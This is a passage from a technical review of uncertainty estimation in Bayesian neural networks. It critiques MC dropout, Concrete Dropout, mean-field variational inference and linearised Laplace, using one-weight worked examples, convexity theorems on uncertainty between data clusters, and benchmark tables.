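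$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i + \lambda \sum_{\text{layers}} \|M\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2n\tau}$$

where $E_i$ is the error on example $i$, $\tau$ is one divided by the noise variance, and $l$ sets the width of the prior (a larger $l$ means a narrower prior). This is dropout with weight decay. The variance of a prediction is then the variance of the outputs over many masks, plus the noise variance $1/\tau$.

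Gal and Ghahramani supported the derivation with results on ten regression datasets, where MC dropout had a better test log-likelihood than two rival Bayesian approximations every time. The test points came from the same datasets as the training points, and they tuned $\tau$ on validation data, so the comparison does not show whether the spread has the right size. On Boston house prices, a network without dropout scored −2.59, compared with −2.46 with dropout and −2.57 for the better rival.

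The derivation also does not show how close the best $q$ in the family comes to the posterior. Every $q$ in the family has the same form, with each unit either fully present or fully absent, and training cannot change that form.

### One weight, with a hundred observations or a million

In 2016, Ian Osband objected that the dropout distribution does not narrow the way a posterior should as data accumulate. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2020) restates his calculation and corrects an error in it. The smallest case of the calculation has a single weight.

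Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $w x$, with no weight decay. Dropout replaces $w$ with $m z$, where $z$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. The expected squared error over the training set is

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[(y_i - m z x_i)^2\big] = \sum_i y_i^2 - (1-p)\Big(2m\sum_i x_i y_i - m^2 \sum_i x_i^2\Big)$$

and its minimum is at $m = \sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2$. This is the ordinary least-squares slope, $b$, whatever the dropout rate. At prediction time, the sampled weight is therefore $b$ with probability $1-p$ and 0 with probability $p$, so the standard deviation of the prediction is

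$$|b x|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This formula does not include the number of observations, so with $p = 0.1$, $b = 2$ and $x = 5$, the standard deviation is 3 whether there are a hundred observations or a million. Suppose that the noise variance is 1, the prior is flat, and every training input has size 1. The true posterior for the slope then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the standard deviation of the prediction at $x = 5$ is 0.5 with a hundred observations and 0.005 with a million. It is close to the dropout value of 3 only when there are about three observations.

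The average prediction is also too low, at 9 instead of 10. Most software divides the surviving units by $1-p$ to prevent this, but in this example training then shrinks $m$ by the same factor, so the sampled weights are again 0 and $b$.

If $b$ is 0, every mask gives the same prediction, so the predictions have no spread at any input. Yet the true posterior over the slope is just as wide after a hundred observations with a slope of zero as after a hundred with a slope of two. Dropout's spread measures how much the prediction depends on the units it removes, not how uncertain the slope is.

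In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) state the objection in a form that applies to any architecture. If training minimises an average loss plus a fixed penalty, copying the whole dataset many times does not change the average, the trained network or its dropout distribution. They call the result "somewhat contrived", since new data are rarely exact copies of old data. A defender of dropout could add that the penalty should not be fixed, because the formula for $\lambda$ makes weight decay weaker as $n$ grows.

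Weakening the weight decay does not make the spread shrink in the one-weight example. With a standard normal prior on the weight, the best $m$ is $b\,n/(n+1)$. If the least-squares slope stays at 2, dropout's standard deviation at $x = 5$ rises from 1.5 after one observation to 2.97 after a hundred, and then approaches 3. The spread grows because weight decay shrinks the weight less as the number of observations increases.

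Verdoja and Kyrki worked out the case of $K$ weights that together predict a constant, with no inputs and no separate bias term. If the average of the observed values is $\bar y$, the variance across masks is

$$\frac{K p (1-p)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-p) + p\big)^2}$$

For large $K$ this is close to $p\,\bar y^2 / (K(1-p))$, so widening the network shrinks the variance but adding data does not. The variance also depends on where the measurement scale has its zero. A model of this kind that predicts a room temperature of 20 degrees Celsius would give a spread about 15 times as large if the same data were in kelvins.

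They checked the formula with 500 weights and 3,200 observations. With a dropout rate of 0.2, it predicts a variance of 0.050, whatever the noise in the data. The measured variance was 0.058 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when it had a standard deviation of 10. They attribute the differences to sampling noise, although the second value is about 50% above the prediction. Either way, the variance depends far too little on the noise in the data. With a flat prior, the true posterior variance of the mean would be 0.0003 in the first case and 0.031 in the second.

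Small nonlinear networks behaved similarly. Without an output bias, their spread followed the size of the predicted value and the dropout rate. A network with an output bias, trained on noisy data around a constant 0.5, learned to predict with the bias alone and set its weights to zero, so its spread disappeared, as in the one-weight example with $b = 0$. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, because later nonlinear layers can weaken the link between output size and spread.

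Gal and Ghahramani had reported a more favourable result. They trained a network on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and by the end of training the uncertainty was almost the same for both. They took this as a sign that the spread was converging to that of the underlying Bayesian model. But in the one-weight example, the higher rate gives a spread a third larger, however long training lasts. A single small dataset is weak evidence for a general claim of convergence, particularly since Verdoja and Kyrki found that the dropout rate mattered in every network they describe.

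### When only the ranking matters

A spread of the wrong size can still help with OOD detection, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank inputs. In the one-weight model, the standard deviation is proportional to $|x|$ under both dropout and the true posterior, so the two methods rank inputs identically as long as $b$ is not zero.

This agreement fails when there is a second input. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, gives the exact solution for dropout in linear regression with a standard normal prior. Suppose the second input was 0 in every training example. According to Gal's formula, its trained weight is then exactly 0, so masking it changes nothing. For a new example in which the first input is 0 and the second is 5, dropout therefore gives a standard deviation of 0. Under the true posterior, the second weight keeps its prior standard deviation of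 1, so the prediction has a standard deviation of 5. Dropout thus ranks this input among the least uncertain, even though it differs clearly from every training example. Nonlinear networks will rarely be this clear-cut, and their spread between two groups of training data raises a related problem, but the example shows that correcting the scale of dropout's uncertainty would not be enough.

### Choosing or learning the dropout rate

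The usual reply is that the dropout probability $p$ should depend on the data. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept the core of the objection and write that $p$ has to fall to zero in the limit of infinite data. They describe a fixed $p$ as a degeneracy because the network can then reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights.

The simplest remedy is to train networks with several dropout rates and keep the one with the best log-likelihood on validation data. This takes a lot of computation, and if each layer has its own rate, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers. It also selects the rate that works best on inputs that resemble the training set. In the one-weight example with plenty of data and the correct noise level, the best rate is close to zero, because any chance of sampling $w = 0$ makes predictions worse.

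If the assumed noise level is too low, a higher dropout rate can improve the validation score by making up for the missing noise. In *Deep Insights*, for example, networks with the noise variance fixed at 1/50 failed to cover the scatter in the data without dropout, but covered it increasingly well as the dropout rate rose. The rate that validation selects in this setting partly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, although MC dropout is supposed to capture epistemic uncertainty.

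Concrete Dropout learns the rate during training. The KL term contains a part that involves $p$, which ordinary dropout can ignore because its rate is constant. For a layer with $K$ inputs, and after division by $n$, this part is

$$-\frac{K}{n}\,\mathcal{H}(p), \qquad \mathcal{H}(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The function $\mathcal{H}$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so this term pushes the rate towards one half, more strongly in wider layers and more weakly with more data. The error on the training examples pushes the rate down. Because each unit is either on or off, the loss has no usable gradient with respect to $p$, so Gal and colleagues replace the zeros and ones with random numbers between 0 and 1, most of them very close to 0 or 1. These numbers are drawn from the Concrete distribution, which gives the method its name.

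In linear regression this does make the spread vanish in the end. *Deep Insights* contains a proof that the best dropout rate tends to zero as the data grow, so that the approximate posterior collapses to a point. The speed of the collapse is another matter. With one weight, noise variance 1, training inputs of size 1 and a prior wide enough to ignore its pull on the weight, minimising the objective over $p$ gives

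$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{-n b^2/2}$$

The right-hand side is the likelihood of the data if the weight is 0, divided by their likelihood if it is $b$. The learned rate is therefore the posterior probability that the weight is 0 if 0 and $b$ are the only candidates and are equally likely beforehand. A few observations are enough to decide between 0 and $b$, but not to tell whether the slope is 1.9 or 2.1. The table gives the standard deviation at $x = 5$ for a least-squares slope of 2.

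| Observations | True posterior (flat prior) | Dropout, rate fixed at 0.1 | Dropout, learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3 | 0.00045 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3 | below $10^{-42}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 3 | effectively 0 |

Learning the dropout rate changes the spread from too large to far too small. If $b$ is 0, the learned rate is one half, and the spread is still zero.

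Large networks behave less drastically, because $K$ is large. Gal and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 1,024 units on points from a noisy straight line. The learned dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 in every layer with ten points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic spread fell too. On handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers went to zero as the training set grew, while those in later layers changed little. A simulated agent balancing a pendulum became less uncertain as it gathered experience, and it matched the reward of an agent with a fixed rate of 0.1. These changes all go in the right direction, but the experiments did not include an exact posterior, so they can't show whether the spread had the right size.

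The gains in prediction were modest. On nine regression datasets, the better of two versions of Concrete Dropout had a higher test log-likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on four and a lower one on five. When Gal and colleagues used it to label the parts of road scenes, it scored 67.4 for overlap with the correct regions, against 67.2 for a hand-tuned rate, and its calibration improved. The method's main advantage is avoiding a search over dropout rates. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that it improves the approximation as data accumulate, but note that nothing guarantees how fast it converges or how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference.

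A more recent attempt at repair leaves the masks alone and changes the formula for uncertainty. Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, take the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ of the predicted class's probability over 100 passes and treat them as if they came from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. For $K$ classes, the uncertainty is

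$$u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{v} - 1$$

With ten classes and $\mu = 0.9$, a variance $v$ of 0.01 gives $u = 1.25$, and a variance of 0.001 gives $u = 0.11$. Both $\mu$ and $v$ come from ordinary MC dropout, so if every mask produces the same wrong probability, $v$ and the reported uncertainty are both 0.

A network trained on handwritten digits had a median uncertainty of 0.33 on familiar test digits and 19.19 on pictures of clothing. On digits covered in heavy noise, accuracy fell from 99.25% to 9.74%, about the level of guessing, but median uncertainty rose only to 0.53. Hoblos and colleagues compared their method with two others that predict Dirichlet distributions but not with unmodified MC dropout, so the results don't establish that the new formula improves on the old one.

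### Gaps in the derivation

Critics have also questioned whether the variational objective is well defined. A dropout distribution puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, one for each mask. A Gaussian prior and its posterior both give each exact setting a probability of zero. The KL divergence between any dropout distribution and either of them is therefore infinite, so minimising it is meaningless.

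Gal's derivation avoids this by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian. *Deep Insights* acknowledges that the resulting objective contains a constant that grows without limit as these Gaussians get narrower. Training can proceed as before because the constant does not involve $M$. But the constant depends on the width of the prior, so using the objective to choose that width could produce a prior so narrow that the data have no effect on the model.

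The thesis then proposes a discrete prior, which gives probability only to the finite set of numbers that a computer can represent. This makes the divergence finite and leaves the terms that matter for training unchanged. It fixes the mathematical problem but does not bring the dropout distribution closer to the posterior. In the one-weight example with a million observations, the posterior standard deviation of the weight is 0.001. Dropout still puts a tenth of its probability on a weight of 0, which is 2,000 standard deviations from the least-squares slope.

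Gal describes a visible example of this in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), the web page that introduces his thesis. If a network has a single input and a first-layer dropout rate of 0.1, a tenth of the sampled functions are zero everywhere, because the mask removes the input. He writes that one might not believe a posterior should behave like this, and suggests setting the first layer's rate to zero. That removes the zero functions, but it also treats the first layer's weights as known exactly.

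It is also unclear whether the dropout rate is part of the approximation or part of the model. If it is part of the approximation, a rate with a better variational objective should bring $q$ closer to the posterior and, one would hope, improve predictions. *Deep Insights* compares the objective with test log-likelihood for networks with four layers of 1,024 units. The two agreed closely for two settings of the noise level. For a third, a rate of 0.5 had a better objective than no dropout but a worse test log-likelihood. Gal offers several explanations. One is too little data for the size of the model, and the mismatch did disappear with a thousand times as much data. Another is that the rate may be part of the model, like the width of the prior. Changing the rate would then change the posterior that dropout is meant to approximate, so comparing objectives across rates would no longer measure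 the quality of the approximation.

One of Gal's defences starts from a different prior, the "spike and slab", under which each group of weights is exactly zero with some probability and otherwise follows a Gaussian. He derives an approximate posterior that looks much like dropout, since it sets some groups of weights to zero at random. Unlike in ordinary dropout, the probability of a zero depends on the data and differs between groups, and the groups that are not set to zero keep a Gaussian spread. The one-weight example lacks this spread, which would allow a slope slightly above or below 2.

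A related method, variational Gaussian dropout, multiplies units by Gaussian noise instead of switching them off. Its usual prior has a density proportional to $1/|w|$, whose integral near zero is infinite. If the data do not rule out a weight of exactly zero, the posterior's integral is infinite there too, so there is no proper distribution to approximate. Gal and colleagues report that the method performs poorly when it learns the noise level.

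### A test on gym exercises

In *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, Khanal and Zhou (2026) attributed a failure of MC dropout to the method's structure. They trained a network to recognise 120 actions from the movements of 25 body joints recorded in three dimensions. They then tested it on 29,005 exercise sequences from ordinary gym videos, where software had estimated the positions of 17 body points in two dimensions. To fit these into the network, they filled the missing joints and the depth coordinate with zeros. Accuracy fell from 63.2% to 1.6%, while random guessing would give 0.8%.

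The table gives the AUROC of each score for telling gym sequences from familiar ones.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Disagreement in an ensemble of three | 0.981 |
| Highest softmax probability, one pass | 0.943 |
| Distance from the training classes (Mahalanobis) | 0.902 |
| MC dropout entropy, 20 passes | 0.811 |

MC dropout did worse than a plain network's confidence and needed twenty times as many passes. However, the plain network was scored by its highest class probability and dropout by the entropy of its averaged prediction. Without the entropy of a single pass, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from dropout. Detection should also have been easy, since checking for a missing depth coordinate would separate the two datasets almost perfectly.

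In a second test, Khanal and Zhou ranked the gym sequences by uncertainty, kept the most certain ones and measured the error rate among them. It stayed near 100% whether they used 5, 10, 20 or 30 passes, and they conclude that this is "a structural limitation of approximate Bayesian inference under severe covariate shift".

That test is almost uninformative because accuracy was only 1.6%. Even if a perfect uncertainty score kept half the sequences, including every correct one, 96.8% of the kept predictions would be wrong, so every method must have an error rate within a few points of 100%. Choosing at random would give 98.4%. MC dropout and the ensemble both had 99.4%, despite the ensemble's excellent AUROC. The gym data have 99 exercise categories and the network has 120 action labels. The paper does not explain how the two sets correspond, so some sequences may have had no correct answer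 available.

Changing the number of passes could not have settled the matter either, because more passes only give a more precise estimate of the same dropout distribution. In the one-weight example, they estimate the standard deviation of 3 more precisely but don't bring it closer to 0.5. Testing for a structural limit would require changing the distribution itself, for instance by retraining with other dropout rates or with dropout in other layers, on a shift mild enough that the network still gets a fair share of its answers right.

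## Uncertainty in the gap between two groups of training data

The spread of MC dropout's predictions can vary across inputs in the wrong way, as well as being too large or too small overall. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, using a regression problem with two input variables. Their training points form two groups, centred on (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with no points between them. A sound method should give low uncertainty at each group and higher uncertainty in the gap.

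The networks had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Two methods served as references for the exact posterior: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and the Gaussian process that a BNN approaches as its hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. Their predictions were almost the same, and both were much less certain in the gap than at the data. Mean-field variational inference and MC dropout were about as confident in the gap as at the data. Their missing uncertainty is therefore a result of the approximations rather than the model.

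### Why dropout cannot be less certain in the gap

Suppose dropout acts on the hidden units of such a network but not on its inputs. The output is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i z_i \max(0, a_i(x))$$

where $a_i(x)$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and $z_i$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. The $z_i$ are independent and each has variance $p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2 \max(0, a_i(x))^2$$

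A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The function $\max(0, a)^2$ is convex because it is zero for negative $a$ and follows a parabola for positive $a$. Since $a_i(x)$ changes linearly with $x$, each term in the sum is convex in $x$. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, so the variance is convex.

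If the variance is 0.2 at $x = -1$ and 0.4 at $x = 1$, the line between these values is at 0.3 when $x = 0$. The variance there can therefore be at most 0.3, no matter how little training data the gap contains. With several inputs, the same argument applies along every straight line.

This limit holds for every choice of weights and every dropout rate, so better optimisation or a different prior cannot remove it. To check this, Foong and colleagues trained a network directly to match a variance curve with a peak in the gap, instead of using the usual training objective. The network's variance curve was almost flat, too low in the middle and too high further out.

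Dropping inputs as well creates another problem, even in deep networks. If a network has a single input, as in Gal's example, that input then has no effect on the output in a fraction $p$ of the samples. Foong and colleagues prove that if the standard deviation of the predictions is below $\epsilon$ at two points, the mean predictions there can differ by at most $2\epsilon\sqrt{2/p}$. For $p = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this limit is about 0.9, so if the true values at the two points are 0 and 2, the network cannot predict both correctly with this much confidence.

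### The weaker limit for mean-field Gaussians

Mean-field variational inference makes the first layer's weights random too, and its variance need not be convex. For one hidden ReLU layer with independent Gaussian weights, Foong and colleagues prove a more limited result. Let $r$ be a point on the line segment between $u$ and $v$. Then

$$\text{Var}[f(r)] \le \text{Var}[f(u)] + \text{Var}[f(v)]$$

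if either of these conditions holds:

- The segment passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $u$ and $v$.
- The segment is parallel to one input axis and crosses the plane where that input is zero, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $u$ and $v$.

With variances of 0.2 and 0.4 at −1 and 1, the variance at 0 can be at most 0.6 instead of 0.3. The network can be somewhat less certain in the gap, but if the variance is close to zero at both groups, the variance between them must be too. The result depends on where the origin is, so it does not apply to a gap between 9 and 11. But in experiments with random clusters in five dimensions, the uncertainty was also missing along lines that the theorem does not cover.

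Independent weights cause this problem because a function can vary in the gap and still fit the data only if its weights change together. Take the function $w\max(0, x - k)$, which is flat up to $x = k$ and then rises with slope $w$. Suppose it must equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. The pairs $k = 0.2, w = 1.25$ and $k = 0.6, w = 2.5$ both fit, but at $x = 0.5$ they give 0.375 and 0. If $k$ and $w$ vary independently, the method also samples $k = 0.2, w = 2.5$, which gives 2 at $x = 1$. To avoid such errors, a mean-field method has to let its weights vary very little, which also removes the spread of its predictions in the gap.

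An earlier workshop paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019), isolated this effect by fixing the first layer of a trained network. The variance was convex when the output weights were independent, and allowing correlations between them gave more uncertainty in the gap with the same hidden units.

### What a second hidden layer makes possible

Neither limit applies to networks with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that such a network can come as close as one likes to any continuous mean function $g(x)$ and any continuous, non-negative variance function $h(x)$ on a closed and bounded region. This holds for mean-field Gaussians and for dropout on the hidden units. In the Gaussian case, the hidden layers are almost free of randomness and compute $g(x)$, up to a constant, and $\sqrt{h(x)}$. The output is then approximately

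$$f(x) \approx g(x) + s\sqrt{h(x)}$$

where $s$ is a single output weight with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance is therefore $h(x)$, even if $h$ has a peak in the gap. However, every sampled function in this construction lies on the same side of $g$ at all inputs, which is unlikely to resemble the true posterior. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find such weights.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, are more optimistic about depth. They prove that a sufficiently wide network with two hidden layers can match the whole distribution of predictions at each input, under some smoothness conditions. They also show how several layers of independent weights can act like one layer of correlated weights. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent and $a$ and $b$ have non-zero means, the products $ac$ and $bc$ are correlated because both contain $c$. Multiplying weight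 matrices produces many such products. In a linear network, three layers are enough to correlate every pair of entries in the combined matrix, though not in every possible pattern. They extend this result only partly to nonlinear networks.

Farquhar and colleagues looked for the same effect in the true posterior. They ran HMC on networks with about 1,000 weights, then fitted two Gaussians to the samples around a single peak, one with correlations between weights and one without. Leaving out the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but made almost no difference in deeper ones. However, they started every chain at a solution found by mean-field variational inference, which may have favoured peaks that a Gaussian without correlations fits well. HMC also sampled the deepest ReLU networks poorly, with test accuracy of only 74.6% at ten hidden layers, compared with 99.1% at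 one.

Their evidence from large networks is mixed. On ImageNet, methods with and without correlations between weights reached similar accuracy. But for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weight settings collected during training, leaving out these correlations roughly doubled the calibration error, from 0.020 to 0.046 in one architecture and from 0.028 to 0.057 in another. None of these comparisons measured uncertainty in a gap between groups of training data.

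### What trained deep networks did

Foong and colleagues compared trained networks with the Gaussian process at 300 points from one group of data to the other. At each point, they divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by the network's, so a ratio above 1 means the network is overconfident. Mean-field variational inference and MC dropout were often overconfident by a factor of about ten in the gap, and somewhat underconfident at the data. Networks with up to ten hidden layers did no better. A narrower prior reduced the overconfidence in the gap but increased the underconfidence at the data.

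*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) reports the same combination in linear regression, where mean-field variational inference overestimates variance on familiar data and underestimates it on OOD data. Widening all the error bars would therefore worsen the overestimate on familiar data.

Poor optimisation alone does not explain the results for deep networks. Foong and colleagues first trained two-layer networks to match the reference mean and variance, including the extra uncertainty in the gap. They then switched gradually to the standard variational objective. The uncertainty in the gap disappeared, so training had moved the networks away from a good solution they had already reached.

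The likely reason is that the objective penalises the distance between the weight distribution and the prior, whatever function the weights compute. A network that represents the gap well may need many weights with narrow distributions, which are far from a broad prior and so incur a large penalty. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions in their own proof may score badly for this reason. The extra width their proof requires can also be harmful, as the title of *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) indicates.

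Farquhar and colleagues reply that the experiments used small networks and little data. As a counterexample, they trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,500 points from a noisy sine curve with a gap in the middle. The network showed some extra uncertainty in the gap, though less than HMC. This was a single run, and the temperature, which changes the balance between prior and data, was 65 instead of the standard 1. The result shows that a deep mean-field network can represent extra uncertainty in the gap, but not that standard training produces such a network.

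*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) offers some further evidence that depth helps mean-field variational inference. As ReLU networks grew from one to six layers, its predictions became more accurate overall and its intervals contained the true values more reliably. HMC's performance declined over the same range, so a method that beats HMC in a deep network is not necessarily closer to the exact posterior.

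The consequences were clearer on Naval, a dataset of 11,934 ship propulsion measurements with 14 inputs each. Foong and colleagues started with five labelled examples and used active learning, repeatedly adding the example with the highest predicted variance. The table compares the root-mean-square error after 50 of these additions with the error after adding 50 random examples. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

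| Method and choice of examples | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, most uncertain | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| MC dropout, most uncertain | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

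Choosing training examples by uncertainty cut the Gaussian process's error by about two thirds. The mean-field network with one hidden layer did far worse with this method than with random examples, because the method kept selecting points at the outside of the data and missed whole clusters near the centre. Adding layers reduced the harm, but with four layers, choosing by uncertainty was still only about as good as choosing at random, and part of the apparent improvement came from random selection getting worse.

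### Linearised Laplace as a remedy

The Gaussian that the Laplace approximation fits around the MAP solution can keep the correlations between weights that mean-field methods discard. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ depends on how sharply the posterior density falls in each direction. Drawing weights from this Gaussian and running the network often gives very poor predictions, because the samples include weight settings that do not fit the data. The linearised version replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around the MAP weights. Its predictive variance, leaving out noise, is

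$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x), \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n} g(x_n)g(x_n)^\top + \Lambda$$

where $g(x)$ lists how strongly the output at $x$ responds to each weight, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix with one divided by each weight's prior variance. If $g(x)$ resembles the responses at the training inputs, the data have already constrained the relevant combination of weights, and the variance is small. In a gap, $g(x)$ can point in a direction that the data constrain less, so the variance rises.

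*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) gives the usual argument for why adding an approximation improves the predictions: the common formula for $\Sigma$ already treats the network as linear in its weights, so the predictions should do the same.

In their workshop paper, Foong and colleagues found that linearised Laplace, like HMC, was confident at two groups of points on a sine curve and less certain between them. They also built gap tests from nine standard regression datasets. For each input in a dataset, they sorted the examples by that input and held out the middle third as the test set. The table gives the average log-likelihood (higher is better) on two of the datasets for networks with one hidden layer.

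| Method | Energy, ordinary test | Energy, gap test | Naval, ordinary test | Naval, gap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP solution | −1.12 | −104.53 | 5.48 | −260.25 |
| Mean-field variational inference | −0.82 | −100.16 | 5.79 | −385.33 |
| Variational inference with correlations | −1.76 | −9.22 | 3.37 | 2.18 |
| Laplace, sampled | −2.77 | −14.08 | 3.19 | 2.20 |
| Laplace, linearised | −0.82 | −6.49 | 6.40 | −15.66 |

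Mean-field variational inference does well on ordinary test splits, so they would not have revealed its failure in the gap. Foong and colleagues single out linearised Laplace as the only method that did well on the ordinary tests and avoided catastrophic failure on the gap tests. That assessment is generous for the Naval dataset, where its score fell by 22 and two other methods did much better in the gap. Those two methods were less confident everywhere, which hurt them on the ordinary test. On most of the other datasets, even the MAP solution handled the gaps, possibly because some gaps are harmless. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) points out that a gap in an input that does not help prediction need not increase uncertainty.

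Linearised Laplace also has practical limits. Inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, so a network with twice as many weights takes eight times as long. ReLU units made the uncertainty jump between neighbouring inputs, so Foong and colleagues used smooth tanh units. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the straight-line approximation can be poor far from the training data, which is a serious weakness for OOD detection.

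According to Gillis and Trappenberg, most practical Laplace variants treat only the last layer as random. This keeps the matrix small but leaves the earlier layers fixed, which is probably why the last-layer methods were weak in the 2019 benchmark. *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019) tested Bayesian regression on the last layer. One version represented uncertainty in the gap even worse than the MAP solution did, although it did better at the edges of the data.

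### Inputs between known classes

In a classifier, the theorems apply to the raw score for each class, before the softmax step. Suppose a network with one hidden layer separates cats from dogs using a single score, where positive values mean "cat", and MC dropout gives the score a standard deviation of 0.5 at both groups of training images. At an unfamiliar input halfway between them, the standard deviation can be at most 0.5. If the mean score there is 0, the network predicts "cat" with 50% probability, so the entropy is high even though the samples vary little. If the mean score is 3, the network predicts "cat" with about 95% confidence, and entropy and mutual information are both too low to give much warning. A posterior with the same mean but a standard deviation of 3 would lower the average probability to about 80%, and its samples would disagree far more.

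Some classifiers do become less certain between classes. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) blended pairs of handwritten digits, such as a 0 and a 3, and measured epistemic uncertainty across each blend. Averaged over all 45 pairs, one version of its network was most uncertain near the middle and least uncertain near the original digits. The one-layer theorems do not rule this out in deeper networks.

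The theorems are less informative about ordinary photographs. A picture of a house number rarely lies on a straight line between two training photographs of animals, and the mean-field limit weakens quickly as inputs are added. For a whole box around the origin rather than a single line, the limit is the sum of the variances at all the corners. Farquhar and colleagues point out that ten inputs give 1,024 corners, so the variance inside could be 1,024 times the average at the corners. The theorems are therefore most useful for problems with few inputs, such as predicting temperatures between weather stations, and cannot by themselves explain poor OOD detection on images.

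## Training variational networks with millions of weights

Foong and colleagues found that training could move a two-layer network away from weight distributions that represented the gap well. Much of the explanation lies in the objective that variational training maximises, and the problem can get worse as networks grow. For a distribution $q(w)$ over the weights, a prior $p(w)$ and a training set $\mathcal{D}$, the objective is

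$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

This is the expected log-likelihood minus the divergence from the prior, which is the negative of the objective in the derivation of MC dropout.

### How the divergence adds up

In mean-field variational inference, weight $i$ has a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation $s$, the divergence has a closed form:

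$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i \left[\ln\frac{s}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

A weight that keeps its prior distribution contributes nothing to the sum. With $s = 1$, giving a weight a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds $2.303 + 0.005 - 0.5$, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). Doing this to a million weights adds about 1.8 million nats.

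Fitting the training labels cannot offset a penalty of that size. A model that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a log-likelihood of $-\ln 10$ per image, or about −115,000 for 50,000 images, and a perfect model has a log-likelihood of zero. Fitting every label therefore gains at most 115,000 nats over guessing, which would offset the narrowing of about 64,000 weights. Guessing adds little penalty, because only the last layer's weights have to be close to zero. So the best solution must leave most of a million weights near the prior, or narrow all of them only slightly. A penalty of 115,000 nats spread evenly over the million weights corresponds to reducing each standard deviation from 1 to about 0.68.

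These figures depend on the ratio of $\sigma_i$ to $s$, so a narrower prior helps only if the weights don't have to narrow too. They also depend on the amount of data per weight, since the possible gain grows with the number of labels.

### Pruned hidden units

The same trade-off appears in much smaller networks. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) trained a mean-field network with 50 hidden units to predict Boston house prices. After training, 39 of the units had almost no effect on the output. For each of these units, the posterior over the outgoing weight was concentrated near zero, and the posterior over the incoming weights had returned to the prior.

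The formula for the divergence explains why this happens. The house price data have 13 inputs, so narrowing all the incoming weights of one unit to a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 23.5 nats to the divergence, while narrowing its single output weight to 0.01 around zero adds only 4.1. Once the output weight is that narrow, the incoming weights no longer affect the predictions and can return to the prior, where they add nothing to the divergence. The output weight can't also return to the prior, because it would then add noise to every prediction.

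Trippe and Turner call this overpruning. With little data, a Bayesian should be unsure about most of the output weights, not confident that they are zero. To check whether poor optimisation was responsible, they generated data from a network with 50 hidden units and started training at the true weights, with little uncertainty. Training still pruned many units, though fewer when there was more data. On the house-price data, the fit to the training set improved and then got worse, even though the objective kept improving.

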